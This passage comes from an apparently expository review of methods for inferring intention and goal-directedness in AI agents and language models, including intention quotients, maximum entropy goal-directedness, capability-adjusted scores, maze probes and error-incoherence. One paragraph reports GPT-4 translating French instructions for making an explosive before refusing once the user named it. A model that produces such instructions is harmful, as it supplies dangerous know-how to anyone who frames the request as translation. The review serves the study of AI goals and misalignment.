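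The two versions agree only if the system responds optimally to every intervention and switches to the alternative whenever it is equally good. Bob, for example, would have to leave the garage alone if the money were guaranteed and he had nothing to gain or lose from burning it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, without such assumptions, the behavioural version applies to any system that adapts. The observer must also use the same causal model as the system, although optimal responses to many different interventions would be some evidence that the system's model is roughly right. The account therefore remains anthropomorphic even when all the evidence is behavioural.

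### Tests on a game-playing agent and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to agents trained by reinforcement learning on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. They use existing experiments comparing agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level with agents trained with it in many places. They also test OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 by adding a sentence to the user's message, and treat a reply with a different meaning as a change of policy.

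| System | Manipulation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent, trained with the coin always at the end | Coin placed directly in front of it | Carries on to the end | Did not intend to get the coin |
| CoinRun agent, trained with coins in many places | Coin placed directly in front of it | No longer heads for the end | Intended to get the coin |
| GPT-4, asked whether to chew aspirin during a possible heart attack | User adds that an ambulance is coming | Recommends aspirin, having first only urged the user to get help | Intended the user to get medical help |
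| GPT-4, told to make the user say "banana" | User mentions a banana | Stops hinting | Intended the user to say "banana" |
| GPT-4, told to make the user say "banana" | User mentions an apple | Keeps hinting | Did not intend the user to say "apple" |
| GPT-4, told that the user will say "banana" only after "monkey" | User says "monkey" | Starts working towards "banana" | Intended "monkey" as a means |

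The CoinRun result is the most informative, because an observer who saw only the training levels would think that both agents wanted the coin. But nobody checked every set of outcomes, so the experiment shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent to run to the end.

The evidence about GPT-4 is weaker. Ward and colleagues show one exchange for each case, and in the banana cases the prompt had already stated the goal. They also describe a case where the method may fail. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have led it to give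 more weight to avoiding harm. A control message that named the explosive without claiming any knowledge of it would have separated the effect of the name from the effect of the claim.

They also concede that it is unclear what counts as a policy for a language model, which is also a problem for Kenton and colleagues' test. If giving a different reply to a different message counts as a change of policy, then the thermostat intends the room to be warm, because it switches its heater off when someone guarantees warmth with a second heater.

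### Comparing an agent with the best and the worst it could do

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures intention by degrees. His doctoral thesis develops a method that he and colleagues published in 2023 for Markov decision processes, models in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. The observer knows the model and the agent's policy, but nothing about its beliefs. She picks an outcome, such as a collision, and computes three probabilities from the current state: the lowest that any allowed policy could achieve (P_min), the highest (P_max), and the one that the agent's own policy achieves (P_agent). From these she gets two numbers:

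agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency here has a narrower meaning than usual. It is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities the agent could give this one outcome. The intention quotient measures how much of that range the agent used to make the outcome more likely. If the lowest probability is 0.05, the highest 0.85 and the actual one 0.75, agency is 0.80 and the intention quotient is (0.75 − 0.05) / 0.80, or 0.875, so the agent has made the outcome almost as likely as it could. For the aim of avoiding the same outcome, the quotient is 1 − 0.875, or 0.125.

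An intention quotient from one state is weak evidence, since a random policy may score highly there by chance. Cano Córdoba averages the quotient over a sequence of states, weighting each state by its agency. Suppose that in the next state the three probabilities are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.71, which gives an agency of 0.10 and a quotient of 0.10. The weighted average is (0.80 × 0.875 + 0.10 × 0.10) / 0.90, or about 0.79, compared with about 0.49 without weighting. The second state gets little weight because the agent could do little there to change the probability.

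In his case study, he draws a conclusion only if average agency is at least 0.5. A quotient of at least 0.75 then counts as evidence of intention, a quotient of at most 0.25 counts as evidence against it, and anything in between is inconclusive. He calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary, and suggests that the people involved agree on them in advance to suit the standard of proof. In the example above, average agency is 0.45, so the observer can't yet conclude anything.

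### A simulated road accident

Cano Córdoba tests the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian near a crossing. A parked truck blocks the car's view, and a puddle makes braking and accelerating less reliable. At each step the car can brake, accelerate or coast. The pedestrian moves at random but tends to use the crossing and avoid the car. The comparison leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because it would be unfair to judge the car's caution against a car that never moves.

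In the recorded accident, the intention quotient is 0.73 but agency is only 0.18. The car could do little on the wet road to cause or prevent the collision, so the program reaches no verdict. It generates counterfactual scenarios in batches of five, keeping the car's and pedestrian's movements but changing the position and slipperiness of the puddle, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck is there. For each scenario, it computes what the driver's policy could and would have done, and adds the results to the average. It stops when it reaches a verdict or a set limit.

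Cano Córdoba compares three drivers. He programmed one to reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, one to ignore the pedestrian, and one to drive cautiously.

| Driver | Scenarios, including the accident | Intention quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
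| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Not intentional |

Someone who saw only the accident would find it nearly impossible to tell the three drivers apart. A single counterfactual scenario with high agency, such as a dry road with no truck, separates them clearly. The method also recovers what he programmed, but he wrote both the drivers and the accident by hand. He notes that a proper validation would compare the scores with people's judgements.

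He suggests that intermediate scores may indicate recklessness or negligence, as with the driver who ignored the pedestrian. But he also says that a policy may fall short of the maximum because training stopped too early or because the agent was balancing several goals. A driver that tried to hit pedestrians but was bad at it could therefore get the same score as one that didn't care whether it hit them.

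The method fails to separate the two effects in Bob's case. He could have made both the payment and the destruction of the car certain by starting the fire, or impossible by doing nothing. Both effects therefore have an agency of 1 and an intention quotient of 1.

Counterfactual scenarios could help. If the car were parked on the next street, Bob would still burn his garage but leave the car alone, so the quotient for the car would be 0. Averaging this with the original case gives 0.5, which yields no verdict. But an expert would have to think of this scenario, because Cano Córdoba's automatic methods keep only scenarios that end in the outcome under study.

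### Intent in law

The law sometimes treats a side effect as intended. In a standard example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows that they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes. Courts in England and Wales can treat their deaths as intended. Lawyers call this oblique intent, as opposed to direct intent, where the result is the person's aim. The US Model Penal Code makes a similar distinction between acting purposely and acting knowingly.

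*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) derives twelve requirements for a definition of intent from such cases. Several are easy to meet. The agent must have had a choice, acted, and been able to cause the result. Both accounts satisfy these, since an agent with no influence on an outcome can't intentionally cause it under the first and has an agency of 0 under the second.

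Another requirement is that someone who directly intends a result also directly intends the necessary means. An English court applied this to a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and found that he had intended to corrupt a public official. Ward and colleagues' definition would also count the corruption as intended, because the man would not have needed to offer the bribe if the mayor had been certain to take one anyway. The intention quotient would be high for the mayor's corruption too, but just as high for any equally certain, unwanted effect of the bribe.

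Ward and colleagues openly leave out one requirement, oblique intent. They deal only with direct intent, so they would not count the passengers' deaths as intended. A court that applied the rule about near-certain side effects could also find that Bob intended to destroy Alice's car. Oblique intent may not be hard to add. In the Law Commission's wording of 1993, a person intends a side effect if he knows that it would occur in the ordinary course of events if he achieved his purpose. An observer who has the agent's causal model can compute how probable the side effect is if the agent achieves its purpose, and Ashton has translated his own definition of oblique intent into the framework of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. The passengers' deaths already score high on the intention quotient, but the score doesn't distinguish direct from oblique intent.

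Ashton also requires the observer to judge foresight by what the agent believed. The intention quotient does not do this, which is its greatest weakness, as Cano Córdoba recognises. He imagines a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80. By the quotient, the car would show evidence of intentional speeding, although it is trying to obey the signs. He replies that for other road users the car is no different from one that speeds on purpose. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but it does not show that the car intended to speed.

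Ward and colleagues' main definition meets this requirement in principle because it uses the agent's own causal model. Ashton expects courts to have an advantage with algorithms because an expert can inspect an algorithm in a way that nobody can inspect a defendant's mind. But he notes that a model-free learner may not explicitly predict the results of its actions, so an expert may find no predictions to examine.

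An unlikely result can still be intended. Otherwise an assassin could escape a murder charge by shooting from so far away that he would probably miss. Ward and colleagues' definition counts the death as intentionally caused in any setting where the shot hits, however rare. Suppose his best possible chance was 1 in 100, and he took it. His intention quotient is 1, but his agency is only 0.01, so Cano Córdoba's thresholds don't settle whether he intended the death. To settle it, the observer would have to add scenarios in which the victim was closer.

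Intent also must not depend on success, since someone can be guilty of attempted murder after missing, or even after shooting a person who was already dead. Ward and colleagues' formula covers only outcomes that occur in a given setting, so if the assassin misses, he has not intentionally caused a death in that setting. Ward and colleagues still consider the requirement met, because intention depends on the agent's model rather than on what really happens. To convict him, a court would have to look at the settings in which he expected to hit. An observer can compute the intention quotient before anyone knows the result, but it would give no evidence of intent if the victim was already dead, because in a correct model nothing the assassin did could affect whether the victim died.

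Ashton requires commitment when a result depends on the agent's future actions. Ward and colleagues assess the intention behind an agent's choice of a whole policy, which already determines its later actions. Cano Córdoba adapts Cohen and Levesque's account of commitment, counting an agent as committed if, from some point on, its intention quotient stays high whenever the outcome is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible.

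Ashton's own definition of direct intent also misclassifies some side effects. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. But an agent counts as aiming at a result if it estimates that some other action would have been less likely to cause it. Ashton defends this as what courts do when they infer a purpose from someone's conduct. By this standard, however, Bob directly intended to destroy Alice's car, and anyone who drives to work directly intends to hit a pedestrian if she knows that she might and that staying at home would make it less likely.

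## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well a goal predicts an agent's choices, whereas Cano Córdoba's intention quotient measures how far an agent made one outcome more likely. To calculate MEG, an observer makes two sets of predictions, one assuming that the agent pursues a particular utility function and the other assuming that it chooses at random. MEG is how much more accurate the first set is than the second.

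Like the method of Orseau and colleagues, MEG builds on Dennett's intentional stance. But it compares a goal's predictions only with chance, not with those of mechanical rules, and it measures goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

### From a goal to a prediction

A utility function shows which action is best, but not how often an agent will fail to choose it. If the observer predicted that the agent would always choose the best action, she would give every mistake a probability of 0, and a single mistake would ruin her prediction. So for each level of success the agent could have, she predicts the most random policy that reaches it, which assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does.

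For a single decision, her predictions have the form

P(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where *s* is what the agent observes, *d* is an action and E[U | d, s] is the average utility of that action. The sum runs over all the available actions. The number β, called the rationality parameter, sets the level of success. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. For any positive β, costly mistakes are less likely than cheap ones.

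The observer keeps the prediction that fits the agent best. The MEG of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ].

Here π′ runs over her predictions and D over the agent's decisions. Pa_D stands for the variables that directly influence a decision, such as what the agent observes, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm is higher when she gave the agent's actual choice a higher probability. The second is the score she would get by guessing at random.

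### A choice between two actions

Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. The cheese is equally often on the left and on the right, and the mouse can smell where it is. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1.

If the mouse goes to the cheese every time, the best prediction gives the cheese a probability of 1, which has a logarithm of 0. Random guessing gives it 1/2, which has a base-2 logarithm of −1. MEG is therefore 0 − (−1), or 1 bit. If the mouse goes to the cheese 75% of the time, the best prediction has a β of about 0.55 and also gives the cheese a probability of 0.75. The average logarithm is then 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about −0.81, so MEG is about 0.19 bits. If the mouse chooses at random, no prediction beats guessing, and MEG is 0.

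The last column of the table converts these scores into a measure of evidence, which is how many times more probable a typical record of ten choices is under the best prediction than under random choice.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG per choice | Evidence from ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 1,024 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 6.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 3.7 |
| 50% | 0 bits | 1 |
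| 25% | 0.19 bits | 3.7 |

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also calculates 0.19 for the 80% case, but it uses natural logarithms, so the result is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits.

A mouse that usually avoids the cheese scores as high as one that usually finds it, because the cheese predicts both behaviours equally well (β is negative for the mouse that avoids it). To distinguish them, an observer can give a minus sign to the score of any policy that does worse than chance. The observer also needs a long enough record. In four trials, a mouse that moves at random has a 1 in 8 chance of always finding the cheese or always missing it, and either record would score a full bit.

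### What the score depends on

The units of utility make no difference, because the observer fits β to the behaviour, so doubling all the utilities halves β. If she instead fixed β at 1, she would assign a probability of 0.88 to each choice made by a mouse that always finds the cheese, and doubling the utilities would raise this to 0.98 although the mouse had not changed.

A system has a MEG of 0 for any utility it cannot affect (Proposition 3.3). This distinguishes MEG from mutual information. The thermostat's actions and the temperature readings share 1 bit of mutual information whether or not the window is open. Its MEG for keeping the room near the setting is also 1 bit per decision when the window is shut, but falls to 0 when the window is open because the heater then has no effect on the temperature. The die-thrower scores 0 either way.

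The thermostat therefore does much better here than in the tests of Heyes and Dickinson or Kenton and colleagues, because MEG covers only the environment in which the observer measures it. For the same reason, an overtrained rat's habit scores as high as a goal-directed action while the food is good. MEG uses random choice as its baseline, so a high score doesn't show that the goal predicts behaviour better than a simple rule such as "press when you see the lever".

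*Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that a policy's MEG score can change when the environment does. Two policies that differ only in their first move may get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of a maze. The paper proposes measuring MEG again under interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues. Unlike their procedure, MEG doesn't require the observer to decide which variables are mechanisms.

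### When the goal is unknown

An observer may suspect that a recommender system is trying to change its users' preferences without knowing in which direction. She can then calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and keep the highest score:

MEG_class(π) = max_U MEG_U(π).

The class might contain every utility function over a chosen set of target variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, three kinds of function matter: those that assign getting the cheese a higher utility than missing it, a lower utility, or the same utility.

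The measure becomes trivial if the choice of targets is too wide. If the targets include the agent's own actions, some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore be uninformative. McGregor and colleagues reached a similar result with worlds that reward only one policy. The observer can avoid this problem by choosing targets outside the system, such as the squares of a maze. She could also penalise complicated utility functions, as Orseau and colleagues do. MEG has no such penalty, so the score is not lowered to account for the observer picking the best of many goals after seeing the behaviour.

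Suppose a dispatcher can affect next week's deliveries only through where the lorries are tomorrow. A further theorem shows that, if every utility function over each target is allowed, her MEG for tomorrow's lorry positions is at least as high as her MEG for next week's deliveries. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the deliveries, but can't tell from the score whether the dispatcher cares about deliveries or just likes to see lorries in certain places.

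### Experiments on the edge of a cliff

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* reports two experiments in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. With a probability of 0.3, wind pushes the agent an extra square upward. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

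In one experiment, the agent took a random action with probability ε and otherwise the best one. In the other, it always acted optimally, but the experimenters enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. They calculated MEG for the actual reward and for an unknown utility function, represented by a small neural network that gave each square a value. The table shows some of the scores, in nats.

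| Policy | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random actions | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.09 |

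Both scores fall as the agent acts more randomly. The score for the actual reward also tends to fall as the goal gets larger, because more policies then do well, which makes success weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. The score for an unknown utility stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behaviour better than the actual reward does.

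In the first row, the best utility function found scores lower than the actual reward. The search probably missed the true best function, which should never score lower than the actual reward. The method guarantees only a lower bound on the best possible score.

The score fell from 37.8 to 2.4 when just 10% of actions were random. A likely reason is that the prediction assigns low probability to serious mistakes, whereas this agent was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. Accounting for its mistakes there requires a low β, which makes the prediction vague everywhere. An agent can therefore do the right thing about nine times in ten and still score close to 0 for the goal it was built to pursue.

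### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard object that the measure confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where every route is equally good, so looking for cheese looks the same as wandering at random. Similarly, a stone that craves cheese but can't move behaves the same as a stone that doesn't crave it. They also imagine a mouse that collects black holes and will fall into one whichever way it goes.

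Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, without further qualification, any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But Proposition 3.3 implies the opposite, since MEG is 0 when the maze contains no cheese to influence. They reply in a footnote that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour in that maze is equally goal-directed. This is true, but it is not a problem for MEG if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, because a maze without cheese provides no such evidence.

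Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the proposition may cover the stone, but are less sure about the black hole, since the mouse's choices still lead to different positions. The proof of the proposition resolves the case, because it requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy is then the only prediction, and MEG is 0. This applies to the black hole too, as long as the utility function doesn't distinguish between routes. If the mouse prefers to arrive late, its choices affect its utility and MEG may be positive. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how the observer sets up the model, but the observer has to choose a utility function in every case.

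MEG has a more serious problem when the mouse is mistaken. Suppose the mouse has always found cheese on the right and keeps running there after the experimenter removes the cheese. MEG for cheese is then 0, although the mouse may want cheese as much as before. Ward and colleagues' definition could capture this goal only if the observer knew the mouse's own model of the maze.

### Which goal, and whose

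The propositions do not resolve the objection about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition added.

An observer can tell possible goals apart by finding a situation where they lead to different behaviour, for example by offering the mouse a different cheese. But there are always more conditions to test, and the highest maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) score does not show which goal is the right description. In CliffWorld, the goal that best predicted the policy's behaviour was narrower than the one the policy was built for. A means can also score higher than the end it serves, according to the theorem about intermediate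 steps.

Other agents raise a different problem, because MEG assumes that only one agent makes decisions and everything else follows fixed probabilities. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, two mice race for the cheese, and one that sees the other walk away has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The propositions don't cover this case. If the second mouse's policy never changes, the observer can treat that mouse as part of the maze and measure the first as usual. If both mice keep adapting, the score describes only the period of measurement.

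Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each measures how well a system fits a particular model. This is a fair description of MEG, which depends on the observer's choice of targets. But the measurements aren't arbitrary, since two observers who choose the same model and environment will get the same score.

### Capability that a model does not use

A score of 0.19 bits could come from a mouse with a good sense of smell that doesn't care much about cheese. It could equally come from a mouse that wants cheese badly but can smell it only well enough to choose correctly three times in four. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure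 it by

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random).

R_actual is the agent's average result on a task, and R_random is the average result of random actions. R_capable is the best average result that any policy with the agent's capabilities could achieve. An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are limited.

The tasks use blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. With three blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair 16.25. Suppose a model could average 16.2 by measuring as carefully as it can, but averages only 15.9. It improves on a random pair by 0.9 centimetres out of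 the 1.2 it could have achieved, so its score is 0.75. A model that could average only 15.6 and does so scores 1, although its towers are shorter.

Everitt and colleagues test each part of the task separately to find out what a model is capable of. They ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 towers, adding errors from this record to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seem tallest. They use the same method for the other tasks.

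| Task | What the model has to do | Capabilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers | The same three, and building |
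| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

In Plan and Execute, 20% of the model's actions turn into random ones, and the environment sometimes adds an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI. Several models scored about 1 on Cognitive Effort, but most scored clearly below 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest overall, and their scores on those two tasks were close enough to 1 that the shortfall may be due to chance. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

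Goal-directedness did not match performance on Plan and Execute. No model solved the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built their towers about as well as when building was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build, but did no better than the other models on the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

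Most of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got a reading of 11.32 centimetres for one of them, which is taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor tower without taking any more.

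Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models usually did better this way than on the full task, so conversation length was not the main cause of their weaker full-task results. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level it was capable of.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If the model is also careless when it has only one block to measure, the experimenters will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. A low score may also reflect a missing ability that none of the subtasks tests, such as working out how the parts fit together, although the transcripts suggest that the models nearly always understood this. The score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to answer briefly may stop measuring early,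 and its low score would then reflect a conflict between goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could in theory handle the stone and the black hole. But for both, the best possible result is the same as the random one, so the formula divides 0 by 0. MEG gives a clearer answer in these cases.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied one model in more detail. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, text maps of square grids that showed its position, the walls and the goal. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 cells and ranged from completely open to full mazes. The model had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time, and the researchers compared its moves with the best ones.

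The experimenters let the model see the whole maze because, when some cells were hidden, they could not tell whether its failures came from weak pursuit of the goal or from a lack of skill. In trials where it could see only the cells near its path, the model retraced its steps for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger OpenAI model, made the same mistakes.

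With the whole maze visible, 97.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. All of its moves were optimal in open grids, compared with 66.6% in full mazes. The experimenters then reflected each maze, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped the start with the goal, or exchanged rows and columns. These changes don't make a maze harder, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance over 300 pairs of mazes. Its success therefore doesn't seem to depend on a habit such as preferring to go right, which could look like pursuit of a goal if the goal were usually on the right.

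The model did respond to a key that should not have mattered. Arghal and colleagues added a key to some mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers also tested a maze with a key but no door, and a maze with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key.

| Maze | Picked up the key | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
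| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 100% |
| Useless key, no door | 17.0% | 98.9% |
| Two routes, useless key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| Two routes, no key | – | 75.5% |

In the maze with no door, 75% of the model's mistaken moves took it towards the key. In the maze with two routes, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs, although doing so brought no benefit. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions in the prompt did not fully override this association.

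The evidence that the key also harmed the model is weak. The success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, and Arghal and colleagues report no significance test. With about 100 runs of each kind, a gap of four percentage points could easily arise by chance. The share of optimal moves was slightly higher with the key (76.0% versus 74.3%).

### Looking for the model's own map

A wrong turn may mean that the model isn't pursuing the goal, or that it has misread the maze and is taking what would be the best route if its reading were correct. Behaviour alone may not distinguish the two, so Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to infer from these numbers what each cell of the maze contained.

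Before the model reasoned about its move, the probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. It usually located the goal and the model's own position to within two steps, but it was poor at finding walls. A simpler, linear probe got only 39.1% of cells right on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 75.7% for the full probe, so the information is there but not in a simple form. After the model reasoned, the full probe's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%.

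Arghal and colleagues then treated the probe's output as the model's map of the maze. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze.

The result is suggestive, but some moves would fit a wrong map by chance. In an open area, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a random move has a considerable chance of counting as optimal. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did in nearly every condition, whereas an accurate record of what the model was using should have predicted them better than the real maze. The decoded map did fit more moves than the real maze when the experimenters allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but this also makes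 it easier for a move to count as optimal.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from a single set of activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned and 66.5% using those from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. With the earlier activations, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Its predictions of five or more moves were more accurate with the earlier activations. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a broad plan towards the next step.

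A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, the experimenters took activations from a maze where the goal or the model was in a different place and copied them into the current run. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying them at all layers at once did. The information that guides the model is therefore probably spread over many layers, and the experiment doesn't show that the model relies on the particular activations the probe reads its map from.

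Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of looking for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. They argue that a network can implement the same goal in many ways, and that a mouse may search for cheese while representing only something yellow. Their experiment doesn't contradict the maze results, because Arghal and colleagues read activations from a single network and looked for representations of locations and moves. But finding the goal's location with a probe does not establish a desire to reach it, because a model that was avoiding the goal would also need to represent its location.

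### Systematic and incoherent errors

If a model fails because it pursues a different goal, it should tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run a model on the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one run to the next. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

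On programming tasks, the correct result for each test is a pass, which counts as 1. If a test passes with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

| How often the test passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

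For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that nearly always succeeds therefore has very incoherent errors, even though the goal of passing the test predicts its results well. The measure describes only the failures, so a high value doesn't mean the model lacks a goal.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming, and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each task at least 30 times. On all of these tasks, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might only reflect difficulty, since harder questions take longer. But when the researchers split the answers to each science question by length of reasoning, those with longer reasoning were more incoherent and about as accurate. The same was true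 of programming runs with more actions.

Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They take this to mean that networks learn the right goal faster than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

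Averaging several answers to the same question reduces the variance in proportion to their number and leaves the bias unchanged. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has already deleted a file can't average over several attempts. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect the failures of advanced systems on long tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

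Their measurements support this only for tasks like the ones they chose. All of these had a clear correct answer, and the researchers saw no important difference between what training had rewarded and what the developers wanted. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias could come to account for most of the error as models improve. Bias can also have causes other than a wrong goal. A model that has learned a false fact, for example, will give the same wrong answer every time. An agent with a consistent wrong goal could also do well on every task until it faced one where that goal and the right one required different actions. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin would have made few errors on its training levels, but once someone moved the coin, its errors would have been almost entirely systematic.

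## Measuring information flow across the boundary between agent and environment

To calculate maximum entropy goal-directedness, an observer has to specify a goal, or at least a class of possible goals. Other measures require neither and are based on how many bits pass between a system and its environment, or stay within the system from one step to the next. An observer can apply them to a machine without any idea of its purpose, but must first decide which parts of the world belong to the machine.

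### Autonomy

In *Autonomy* (2008), Nils Bertschinger and colleagues measure how far a system's next state depends on its own past rather than on its environment. Let S_n be the system's state at step *n* and E_n the state of its environment. If the environment affects the system but not the other way round, the system's autonomy is

A_m = I(S_(n+1); S_n | E_n, E_(n−1), …, E_(n−m)).

This is the number of bits that the system's present state adds about its next state, given the recent history of the environment. When m = 0, that history includes only the environment's present state.

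For the thermostat, we can treat the heater's setting as its state and leave the window open. The temperature reading determines the next setting, so the last setting adds no information and A_0 is 0. The die-thrower also scores 0, because nothing predicts its next setting. A timer that switches the heater on at one step and off at the next scores one bit, because an observer who knows the weather can only guess the next setting unless she also knows the last one. A device as simple as a clock therefore gets the highest score, since the measure counts independence from the environment whether or not it serves any purpose.

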